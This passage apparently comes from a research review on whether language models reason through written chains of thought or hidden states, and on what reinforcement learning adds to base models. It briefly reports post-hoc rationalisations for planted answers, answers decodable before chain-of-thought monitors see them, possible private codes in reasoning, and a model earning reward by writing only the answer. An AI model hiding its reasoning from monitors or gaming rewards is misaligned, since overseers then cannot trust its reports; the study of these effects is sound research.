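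The same experiments weaken the case for breadth-first search. Aswal and colleagues found the expected pattern on ProsQA, with probability gradually concentrating on the categories that led to the right answer. But they found it equally in a control model that received fixed, learned filler tokens instead of the fed-back vectors. The pattern therefore can't show that feeding vectors back produced a search.

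A network should not be able to solve the one-way-street problem in a single pass when the map is large enough. ProsQA is a small version of that problem, so a network might solve it in one pass without a shortcut, but *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) found signs of one. The researchers changed a link in each of 405 puzzles so that the other conclusion became correct, then checked whether the model changed its answer. During one part of Coconut's training, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Over the same period, the share of correctly answered puzzles on which the model switched to the new answer fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

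At a later point in training, the model got 96.8% of edited puzzles right when the edit left the answer the same and 20.9% when the edit changed it, so it wasn't simply confused by the edits. It seems to have learned clues that usually gave the right answer, rather than following the links. A model with written steps did much better on this test. It switched its answer on 72.5% of the puzzles it had originally got right, compared with 16.6% for the version of Coconut that scored best in validation.

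Jin and colleagues also replaced the latent vectors with random noise of the same size. On ProsQA, this affected the answers less and less as training went on. The same happened on GSM8K when the model had to choose between two answers, but when it had to produce the number itself, the noise mattered more over time. Since the problems were the same, the difference must come from the answer format. A choice between two options probably leaves more room for shortcuts. This fits the large drop that Aswal and colleagues found on GSM8K, because their models also had to produce a number.

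Kshirsagar ran a wider set of interventions in chess, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. The model had four latent positions. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 boards:

| What filled the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
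| Random noise of matching size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The model did as well with an average vector as with the real ones, so it wasn't relying on what the real ones contained. They contained little about the board, because the vectors for different boards were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Performance probably collapsed with zeros because that input was unlike anything in training.

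Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the weights and didn't teach the model to use a hidden scratchpad. The second claim is well supported for this model, but the first needs qualifying because the training replaced only two of the five sections of each written analysis with latent steps. The model still wrote the other three, on captures, threats and improvements, before it gave a move, and it did so during the interventions too. Some of the gain in legal moves may therefore have come through that text.

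The results also come from one training run per version, and the model never got better at finding the best move. It matched the chess engine Stockfish's first choice on 9% or 10% of boards throughout. Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics whose results are less clear. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, replacing those steps with random vectors lowered its score by 9.5 points, and skipping them lowered it by 19. The 9.5-point drop suggests that the content of the steps mattered at least somewhat.

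### Reasoning that shrinks with training

Written steps can also become less necessary as a model learns a task. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) followed several models through reinforcement learning on programming questions, GSM8K and common-sense questions. At first the models wrote longer reasoning without becoming more accurate. Then accuracy rose along with length. Eventually length peaked and declined while accuracy held steady. The paper reports that the trained models kept their performance with reasoning switched off, but it gives no numbers for this in the text.

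They compare the process to a person who first has to think through a skill and later performs it automatically. The comparison is reasonable up to a point. The skill was in the weights from the start, in the sense that the weights produced the useful steps. The network now seems able to reach the answer in fewer passes, perhaps because it has learned to combine several steps within its layers or to recognise familiar kinds of problem.

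Two other results from Singh and colleagues support the second, narrower kind of learning. Once the reasoning began to get shorter, performance on the tasks outside training fell quickly and kept falling as training continued. The share of correct reasoning also fell while accuracy rose. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they counted reasoning as correct only if it skipped no steps, so shorter reasoning was more likely to be counted as incorrect.

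Attempts to move written steps into the weights have had mixed success. Implicit chain of thought gradually removes the steps from the training examples, so that the model has to do more of the work internally. When Amos and colleagues tried it with a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 34.0%, about the same as the 34.1% scored by a model trained to answer directly from the start. The method did better than direct training on one set of two-fact questions, with 36.3% against 31.9%, and worse on the other.

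## Does the written chain of thought produce the answer?

Models usually do better on multi-step problems when they write out the steps, but this doesn't show that the content of the steps produces the answer. Writing "17 × 20 = 340" gives a model a readable result, several more forward passes, and the vectors each pass adds to the key-value cache, which later passes can use. Any of these could explain the improvement.

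Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three competing hypotheses:

- Under the text hypothesis, the content of the written steps carries the reasoning. The network needs hidden states to generate the steps, but the steps themselves are what matters.
- Under the hidden-state hypothesis, reasoning is a path through hidden states. The text is a partial interface, which sometimes reports that path and sometimes disturbs it.
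- Under the compute hypothesis, most of the gain comes from extra serial compute, whether the model spends it on text or on something else.

Applied to three common experiments, the hypotheses predict roughly the following:

| Hypothesis | A relevant step is edited | Meaningless tokens of equal length replace the steps | Hidden states change, text stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer follows the edit | Most of the gain disappears | The answer rarely changes |
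| Hidden states | The answer often survives | Some of the gain may remain | The answer changes |
| Compute | The answer often survives | Most of the gain remains | A targeted change does no more than a random one |

### Dots instead of steps

Researchers can replace the written steps with a row of dots between the question and the answer, which keeps the extra tokens but removes their meaning. In 2023 these filler tokens seemed to make no difference, since Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with and without them. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them.

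"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer network on the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. Each digit position is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. The entries 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. On lists of 12 entries, the network scored 66% when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% when a string of dots came before the answer in place of written steps. The version without dots had trained for five times as long. On a related problem with pairs, accuracy was 78.7% for immediate answers, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps.

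Dots can help because the network computes hidden states for each one. On 3SUM, the network can use each dot to add one pair of entries. The next layer can check whether a third entry completes the sum, and at the answer token the network can then check whether any dot has a match. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the network can compute them all at the same time.

With training on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 entries, no better than answering immediately. The network learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help in eight of nine training runs.

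Some recent models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On short chains of equations with invented variable names, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, with its written reasoning suppressed, improved from 31% to 46% on the same task. Filler helped only when it came after the question.

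The effect of filler varies a lot between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on multiplication. The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves through that model's interface, so this figure may partly reflect which responses they counted.

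A gain from filler also doesn't prove that the network used the extra tokens to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from drawing on anything before it, including the question, and Qwen3-235B still improved at multiplication when it had no worked examples, so the filler may only have changed how the model distributed its attention. A drop in accuracy can be misleading too. Lists of animals or fruits reduced another Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero, apparently because it stopped following the short answer format.

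These results count against a strong version of the text hypothesis, since meaningless tokens sometimes provide part of the benefit. They support the compute hypothesis less than Wang suggests, because that hypothesis is about serial compute and dots don't add any. The dots are the same whatever the network works out, so it can process them all in parallel, and the route from question to answer still passes through the same number of layers. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with a reasonable number of dots is still confined to TC0, like one that answers immediately. Dots add only parallel computation, while written steps can also add serial computation, which may be why Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped much less than an ordinary chain of thought on the same problems.

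### Same dots, different cache

Brauer and colleagues also examined the hidden states while the model processed the dots, using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the tokens it most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

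To test whether the model used this information, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the cached vectors at the 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's and changed nothing else. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and it became the output 13% of the time. When they did the same with the chains of equations, the answer changed in 34.7% of pairs but became the other question's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changes disrupted the calculation without carrying over the other question's result.

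The researchers also ran a narrower version of the test on the questions with two facts, replacing the cache only at the 12 positions where the lens could often read the first fact. This had 93% of the effect of replacing the cache at every dot. Replacing it at the other 41 positions had little effect.

The dots were identical in both runs, so the difference can't have come from the text. This is strong evidence that cached hidden states can carry intermediate results without any readable trace. But the model had no written steps to use, so the experiment can't show what happens when it has both written steps and hidden states to draw on.

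Written steps seem to change how the model computes. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with a written chain of thought on chains of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The researchers caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task.

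### Training on wrong steps

Researchers can also test whether the meaning of the steps matters, or only their presence, by training models on wrong steps. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's research group did this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A*, a standard algorithm, finds the shortest path and records every square it considers. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check whether each line of a model's imitation of this record is valid.

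Some models learned only from mazes and their finished paths, while others learned from 50,000 mazes with a correct A* record before each path. The group also trained models on deliberately wrong records, which could improve accuracy too. *Position* (2025), the group's paper against describing intermediate tokens as thoughts, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from the meaning of the steps. It adds that even models trained on correct records sometimes generate invalid ones.

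This is good evidence that steps don't have to be correct to be useful, but weaker evidence about models trained on mostly correct steps. If the steps in training have nothing to do with the maze, relying on them would only hurt, so the network should learn to find the path some other way, whereas training on reliable steps favours using them. The finished path is also a written list of squares, so a model could work out the route one square at a time while writing the answer, even if the steps before it were useless.

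### Removing and resampling steps

The simplest test for a model that already writes sensible steps is to make it skip them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reasoning to Answer* by inserting a short statement that the thinking was finished. On 500 competition mathematics problems, small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored about 10 percentage points higher with their reasoning than without it, and R1 itself scored about 5 points higher.

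These figures probably understate the value of writing out the reasoning. The researchers had also told the models to reason step by step, so a model that skipped the reasoning section could still put its working in the answer. So on at least some problems, the test compares writing one solution with writing two.

Editing a step is more precise, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes 340 to 350 and the model still answers 408. The model may not have used the edited line, or it may have processed it, detected the mistake and recalculated. In the second case the text affected the reasoning even though the answer stayed the same.

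Resampling avoids putting unnatural mistakes into the text. The researcher removes a sentence, lets the model continue from that point many times, and compares the final answers with those from runs that kept the sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines the importance of a sentence S as

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answers after a different sentence) ‖ p(answers after S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the answer is 408 in 90% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and 418 in the rest, the importance is about 0.51. The replacement has to differ in meaning from the original, so a rewording doesn't count.

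*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) used resampling to compare kinds of sentences in two distilled R1 models. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence on the final answer than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. In multiplying 17 by 24, for instance, the decision to split 24 into 20 and 4 would tend to matter more than the line that multiplies 17 by 20.

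The calculations may still be necessary. Deleting a step once can make it look unimportant because the model writes it again. For example, a model that has decided to split 24 will probably calculate 17 × 20 sooner or later, even if one sentence containing that calculation is deleted. *Thought Branches* calls a sentence's tendency to come back its resilience. To account for it, the paper proposes a stricter measure of importance that counts only runs where the idea never reappears.

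What a model writes when it checks its work can also change its final solution. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on a task based on the Tower of Hanoi. In the original puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Both models solved about 95% of the adapted problems at high reasoning effort. Correcting a model's mistaken checks, or introducing errors into correct ones, affected the accuracy of the final solution.

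This can be true even though the survey by Hu and colleagues reports that reflection mostly confirms the model's existing answer and rarely changes it. If most checks find no errors, the answer stays the same. The model might still have continued differently if a check had given a different result, and the Tower of Hanoi study tested this.

The study supports the view that the text helps produce the answer, but doesn't rule out that hidden states do too. It also traced checking behaviour to a small set of experts, blocks of weights that the network selects for each token, whose outputs could make the model start checking. The network produces the check, which then affects what the network does next.

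### Answers that come before the text

If the model already has the answer before it writes the steps, the steps can't have produced it. Researchers look for such early answers with probes, small classifiers trained to predict the answer from the model's hidden states. According to Baherwani and colleagues, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) showed that researchers could decode a model's final answer long before a monitor reading the chain of thought could detect it.

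Wang also cites *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping the model once the probe gave a high probability of correctness reduced accuracy little or not at all. This suggests that much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer.

Even if a probe finds the answer halfway through a chain of thought, the first half may still have been needed, because the hidden states the probe reads already draw on it. A probe at the very start may only pick up a first guess that happens to be right and that later steps could still overturn. Wang therefore treats probe results as suggestive until an intervention shows that the model uses the information the probes find.

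A remembered answer is one way for the model to have an answer early. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, set memory against written reasoning in 11 open models. They used multiple-choice questions that each model had originally answered correctly, and interfered in two ways:

- They added a misleading line to the chain of thought, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and let the model continue.
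- They trained the model to associate the question with a particular wrong answer, then let it reason as usual.

Both methods changed some answers in every setting. When the line and the false memory pointed to the same wrong answer, they had more effect together than either alone. When they pointed to different wrong answers, some responses matched the line and others matched the memory. Both methods had less effect on larger models, and for all models they had less effect in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

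The experiment shows that the text and the weights can each influence the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each normally contributes. An expert's opinion isn't a step in a proof, so a model that ignores it may still be relying on its earlier written steps, or it may not be relying on the text at all. Wang and colleagues interpret resistance to the opinion as a sign of confidence in the earlier reasoning, which is plausible in mathematics but isn't the only explanation.

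The false memories also worked partly through the text. In some cases the retrained model wrote a chain of thought that argued for the planted answer. Wang and colleagues call this a post-hoc explanation, and found it more often in distilled models than in those trained by reinforcement learning. The planted memory influenced the result, but the model may still have needed the misleading argument to get there. The researchers could have tested this by giving the retrained model its original, correct chain of thought and checking whether it still gave the planted answer.

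### An experiment that could decide

Most of these tests change several things at once. Removing a chain of thought removes the words, their hidden states and the extra serial compute. Editing a word changes the hidden states at that position and every later one. Training a model on different steps also changes its weights. We can't use a result to choose between the three hypotheses if all of them can explain it.

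Wang proposes comparing six conditions. For 17 × 24, they could look like this:

1. The model answers normally.
2. The researcher changes a relevant step, such as 340 to 350.
3. The researcher changes the same amount of text without affecting the calculation.
4. The researcher leaves the text alone and changes the hidden states that represent 340.
5. The researcher changes the hidden states by the same amount, but in a random direction.
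6. The model gets extra compute, with no targeted change to the text or the hidden states.

The text hypothesis predicts a large difference between conditions 2 and 3, while the hidden-state hypothesis predicts a large difference between conditions 4 and 5. If extra compute alone produces most of the gains that targeted changes produce, the results favor the compute hypothesis. Wang also wants researchers to measure when the model settles on its answer and to state in advance which results would count against their preferred hypothesis.

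Wang then ran a broader version of this comparison on three models. The hidden-state approach used methods such as steering, which pushes hidden states in a chosen direction. The compute approach used repeated attempts and search. Each approach had the same budget, which counted generated tokens, interventions, tool calls and other operations.

| Task | Set-up | Best approach | Lead over the next best (points) |
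|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum, school mathematics | No required plan and no search | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | The answer depends on a written plan for finding the facts | Text | 2.3 |
| MATH, competition problems | A checker ranks several attempts | Compute | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+, programming | Running code and search | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On GSM8K-Platinum, removing the selected hidden states lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a matched sham change did. Models also scored 4.9 points higher when Wang kept those hidden states and corrupted the text than when he did the reverse. On HotpotQA, they scored 1.9 points lower in the same comparison.

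Wang concludes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers should study hidden states by default. The text can matter more when a task forces the model to use explicit steps, and compute can matter more when the task mainly calls for search. He adds that the default would be in doubt if, with compute matched, changing the text repeatedly had more effect than changing hidden states.

The conclusion is reasonable as advice about where to look, but the experiments support it less than the table suggests. Wang assigned each task to a category in advance and built the set-up to match. On HotpotQA, for example, the answer had to depend on the written plan, so it isn't surprising that the text mattered. The results show that the winner can change with the set-up, but not which set-up is most like ordinary use. The leads are also small, and no other group has yet confirmed the results.

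Comparing the text and the hidden states directly is also a problem, because the text can affect the answer only through hidden states. The network turns every token into vectors before it does anything else. Someone with full control over the hidden states could reproduce the effect of any edit to the text, but not the other way around. So it's unsurprising that changing hidden states has a strong effect. It would be more informative to find an intermediate result that the model uses but that isn't in the text, as in the experiment with identical dots.

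### Problems too long for one pass

The best argument that the written steps produce the answer is based on the network's limited depth. In a long enough problem, later steps need earlier results, and a single forward pass can't complete all the steps. The model can use the earlier results only if it has written them down or they are in the cache.

Written words and cached results are easy to confuse because the network reads both from the cache on later passes. The cached vectors at the first layer depend only on the token and its position, so they represent little more than the written word. Those at higher layers can also contain what the network worked out while processing that token. For "340", they might represent that the number is part of calculating 17 × 24 and that 68 comes next.

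The cache can't replace the written words indefinitely, because a result from the top layer can return to the first layer only through a generated token. Each cached result that builds on an earlier one has to come from a higher layer, so a chain of them ends at the top layer, however many tokens it spans.

This explains why dots help with some problems and not with others. They give the network more places to store results, so it can look up two facts separately and then add them. But a dot is the same whether the previous result was 340 or 350, so it can't carry that result back to the first layer. The cup problem, where the model follows a long list of swaps, requires carrying each result back if the model follows the swaps one at a time. The small models that tracked variables through long series of operations also fit this pattern, since they almost always failed without written steps.

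The network computes each swap in a forward pass, and the written order of the cups records the result between passes. A defender of the hidden-state hypothesis can therefore accept all this and still say that the network does the reasoning. But the written record is necessary, because without it the next pass would have nothing to start from.

The stronger reply is that the written steps may not mean what they appear to mean. A model could use five arbitrary words for the positions of the cups, or encode their order in its punctuation. The depth argument shows only that the tokens must carry the result in some form the network can use. One test is to paraphrase the chain of thought. If the model still gives the same answers, it was probably using the ordinary meaning of the words and not a private code.

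It's also unclear how many practical problems take enough steps for the argument to apply. Many questions take only a few, and a large network may combine those within its layers. The model could then write the steps without using them to get the answer.

Researchers could test the argument with the cups. Suppose the model has followed 500 swaps, and its hidden states show that it is about to write the correct order. The researcher makes it write a wrong order, leaves the earlier cache intact and lets it continue with the next 500 swaps. If the final answer follows from the wrong order, the model used the written words. If it follows from the correct order, the model either recovered that order from the cache or worked it out again from the list.

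The reverse test keeps the correct order in the text but replaces the higher layers' cached vectors at those positions with vectors from a run that reached a different order. If the text hypothesis is right about long problems, the replacement should have less effect as the model writes more new orders afterward.

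## What does reinforcement learning add to the base model?

Base models can write out steps without reinforcement learning, but the training makes those steps lead to the right answer more often. Researchers disagree about whether it only brings out abilities the base model already has or can also add new ones.

### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on its own attempts, which an automatic check scores. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One update works as follows:

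1. The model samples a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from the score of each attempt.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This gives the attempt's advantage.
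5. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

In symbols, with Rᵢ for the score of attempt i, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose two of eight attempts at 17 × 24 reach the correct answer, 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens. Most versions of the method also limit how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability, and some penalize drifting from the starting model.

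Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the attempt is scored only at the end. If a successful attempt contains the mistake "17 × 20 = 350" and a correction two lines later, the update reinforces both. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the difficulty of crediting the right steps to this single late reward.

The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail. Every score equals the mean, so step 3 gives zero for every attempt, and no attempt becomes more or less probable. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts are correct. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success.

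Training weights the rare successes on such problems heavily. A single correct attempt out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, even if it was a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem on which the model earned full reward by writing only the answer, 40. In the same experiments, two small models improved more when they trained on just easy and medium problems than when the training set also included hard ones.

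### What the base model can already do

GRPO can only reinforce what the model produces at least occasionally, which suggests that the base model might be able to solve the same problems without GRPO. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. But on pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, the base models caught up and then moved ahead as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

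This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others. Here is a test with only two problems and invented chances of success:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it has almost stopped solving problem B.

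With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did extend that range.

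Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original wrong answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When sampled 64 times on each problem instead, the base model solved all 29. This is less impressive given that, on average, it was right in 23.5% of single sampled attempts at these problems.

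Some of the gain from training may come from learning the answer format rather than mathematics. In a related model, Du and colleagues found that a short period of reinforcement learning raised the share of responses in the required format from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in that format, but much less when any correct answer counted. A model that could already multiply but put its answers in the wrong place could therefore appear to have learned multiplication when it had only learned the format.

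If training only makes the base model's more probable solutions even more probable, a different way of sampling should produce a similar gain without changing the weights. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete response y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model. With their setting of α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

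Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with 20% each. With α = 2, the equivalent low temperature squares the total probability of each opening, giving 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling squares the probability of each solution before adding them up, giving 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first opening, which leads to the most probable single solution.

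Nobody can calculate p(y)^α for every possible response, so the method approximates it by rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the new version or the old one. The chance of keeping the new version rises with its probability relative to the old one, after a correction for how likely the model is to produce each version when rewriting. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

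On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. On a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Power sampling used no answer key, so the base model's own probabilities must have contained considerable information about which solutions were right. But power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH-500 score to 69.0%.

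### The first two words

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested an even smaller intervention. They supplied the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the best opening they selected was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

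Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models mostly made similar predictions when given the same text. The opening also made responses longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings produced responses about twice as long and scored lower than using no fixed opening.

The word "Okay" matters because of Olmo-3-7B's training data. It opens 83% of the machine-written chains of thought in the model's mid-training data, which is selected text used late in pretraining. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and trained the model again. With the original data, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its responses started with "Chicken", and on one problem it generated a new question about chicken nuggets. The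 same opening scored 37.2% after training on the edited data, about the same as "Okay".

This experiment also raises a question about what "base model" means. Olmo-3-7B's developers had trained it on many chains of thought before any reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities in a model like this, that may be because the model had recently learned them from those chains of thought. The same might not be true of a model trained only on ordinary human writing.

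Random rewards provide surprising evidence that training brings out existing abilities. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some models improved even when the rewards were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from tendencies already in the model. Random rewards didn't help every model, though, so the result is mainly a reason to distrust gains on the models they did help.

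### From single steps to long chains

The GRPO algorithm samples attempts from the current model, not the original one, so each update changes which attempts come next. A solution that the base model almost never writes can therefore become common over successive updates. This is a reason to doubt the argument that reinforcement learning is limited to what the base model can do.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four artificial algebraic systems. In one of them, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as zero and starting again after Z. For example, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The models were trained only on single operations and tested on chains of two to five.

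Suppose a model gets each operation right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all five operations in a chain right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises its accuracy per operation to 70%, that chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The large gain on the chain comes entirely from better accuracy on single operations.

Training on single steps can help because the model succeeds at them more often. By the same numbers, a group of eight attempts at the whole chain would contain a success only about 2% of the time, so GRPO would rarely have anything to reinforce. For eight attempts at a single operation, the chance of at least one success is 94%.

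In the experiment, the starting models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts this as a new ability. Someone who agrees with Yue and colleagues could reply that 128 failures don't show that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would probably succeed if given a few thousand attempts.

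Both sides could accept all of these probabilities, but they would still disagree about whether going from 0.24% to 17% makes something possible or only more likely. In practice, the base model may already be useful if a program can easily test thousands of attempts, but it isn't if a person has to read them.

This experiment also has limitations that make it hard to generalise from. Most of the starting models had already had some training in following instructions, and the experiment departed from standard GRPO by not normalising advantages. Answers counted as correct only if the marked final answer matched exactly, so some of the gain could come from better formatting. Some Llama and Gemma models also became worse at operations they had previously done well.

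### Learning to combine skills

Yuan and colleagues claimed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so that a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) learns to compute f(g(x)). *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this depended on earlier training. Its test problems chained several calculations, each using the result of the one before. If the model had been trained on two-part chains before reinforcement learning, it improved on chains of three to five parts. If it had been trained only on the separate calculations, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement.

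*OMEGA* (2025) also found that after training on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on the individual skills but usually failed on problems that required combining them. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

A difference between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the artificial algebras. A chain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* repeats one kind of operation. A model that can follow instructions can probably already work through a list one item at a time, so it only needs to make fewer mistakes. The combined problems in *OMEGA* required the model to work out how two different skills fit together, which it may never have learned.

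Training directly on combined problems seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

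Some of what models learn through reinforcement learning also carries over to new structures. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and write expressions with structures that hadn't appeared in training. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and still struggled with some of the nested ones.

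The length of training may matter as much as the training problems. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues trained a small model for another 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format. Changes related to formatting had come much earlier, so a study that stops after a short run could mistake those changes for the whole effect of reinforcement learning. A higher average score doesn't show that the model can solve new kinds of problems, because it may just be more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve.

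### Borrowing the trained model's choices

These studies are hard to compare because most use different models, tests and response lengths. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several explanations on the same model and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion weights, with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

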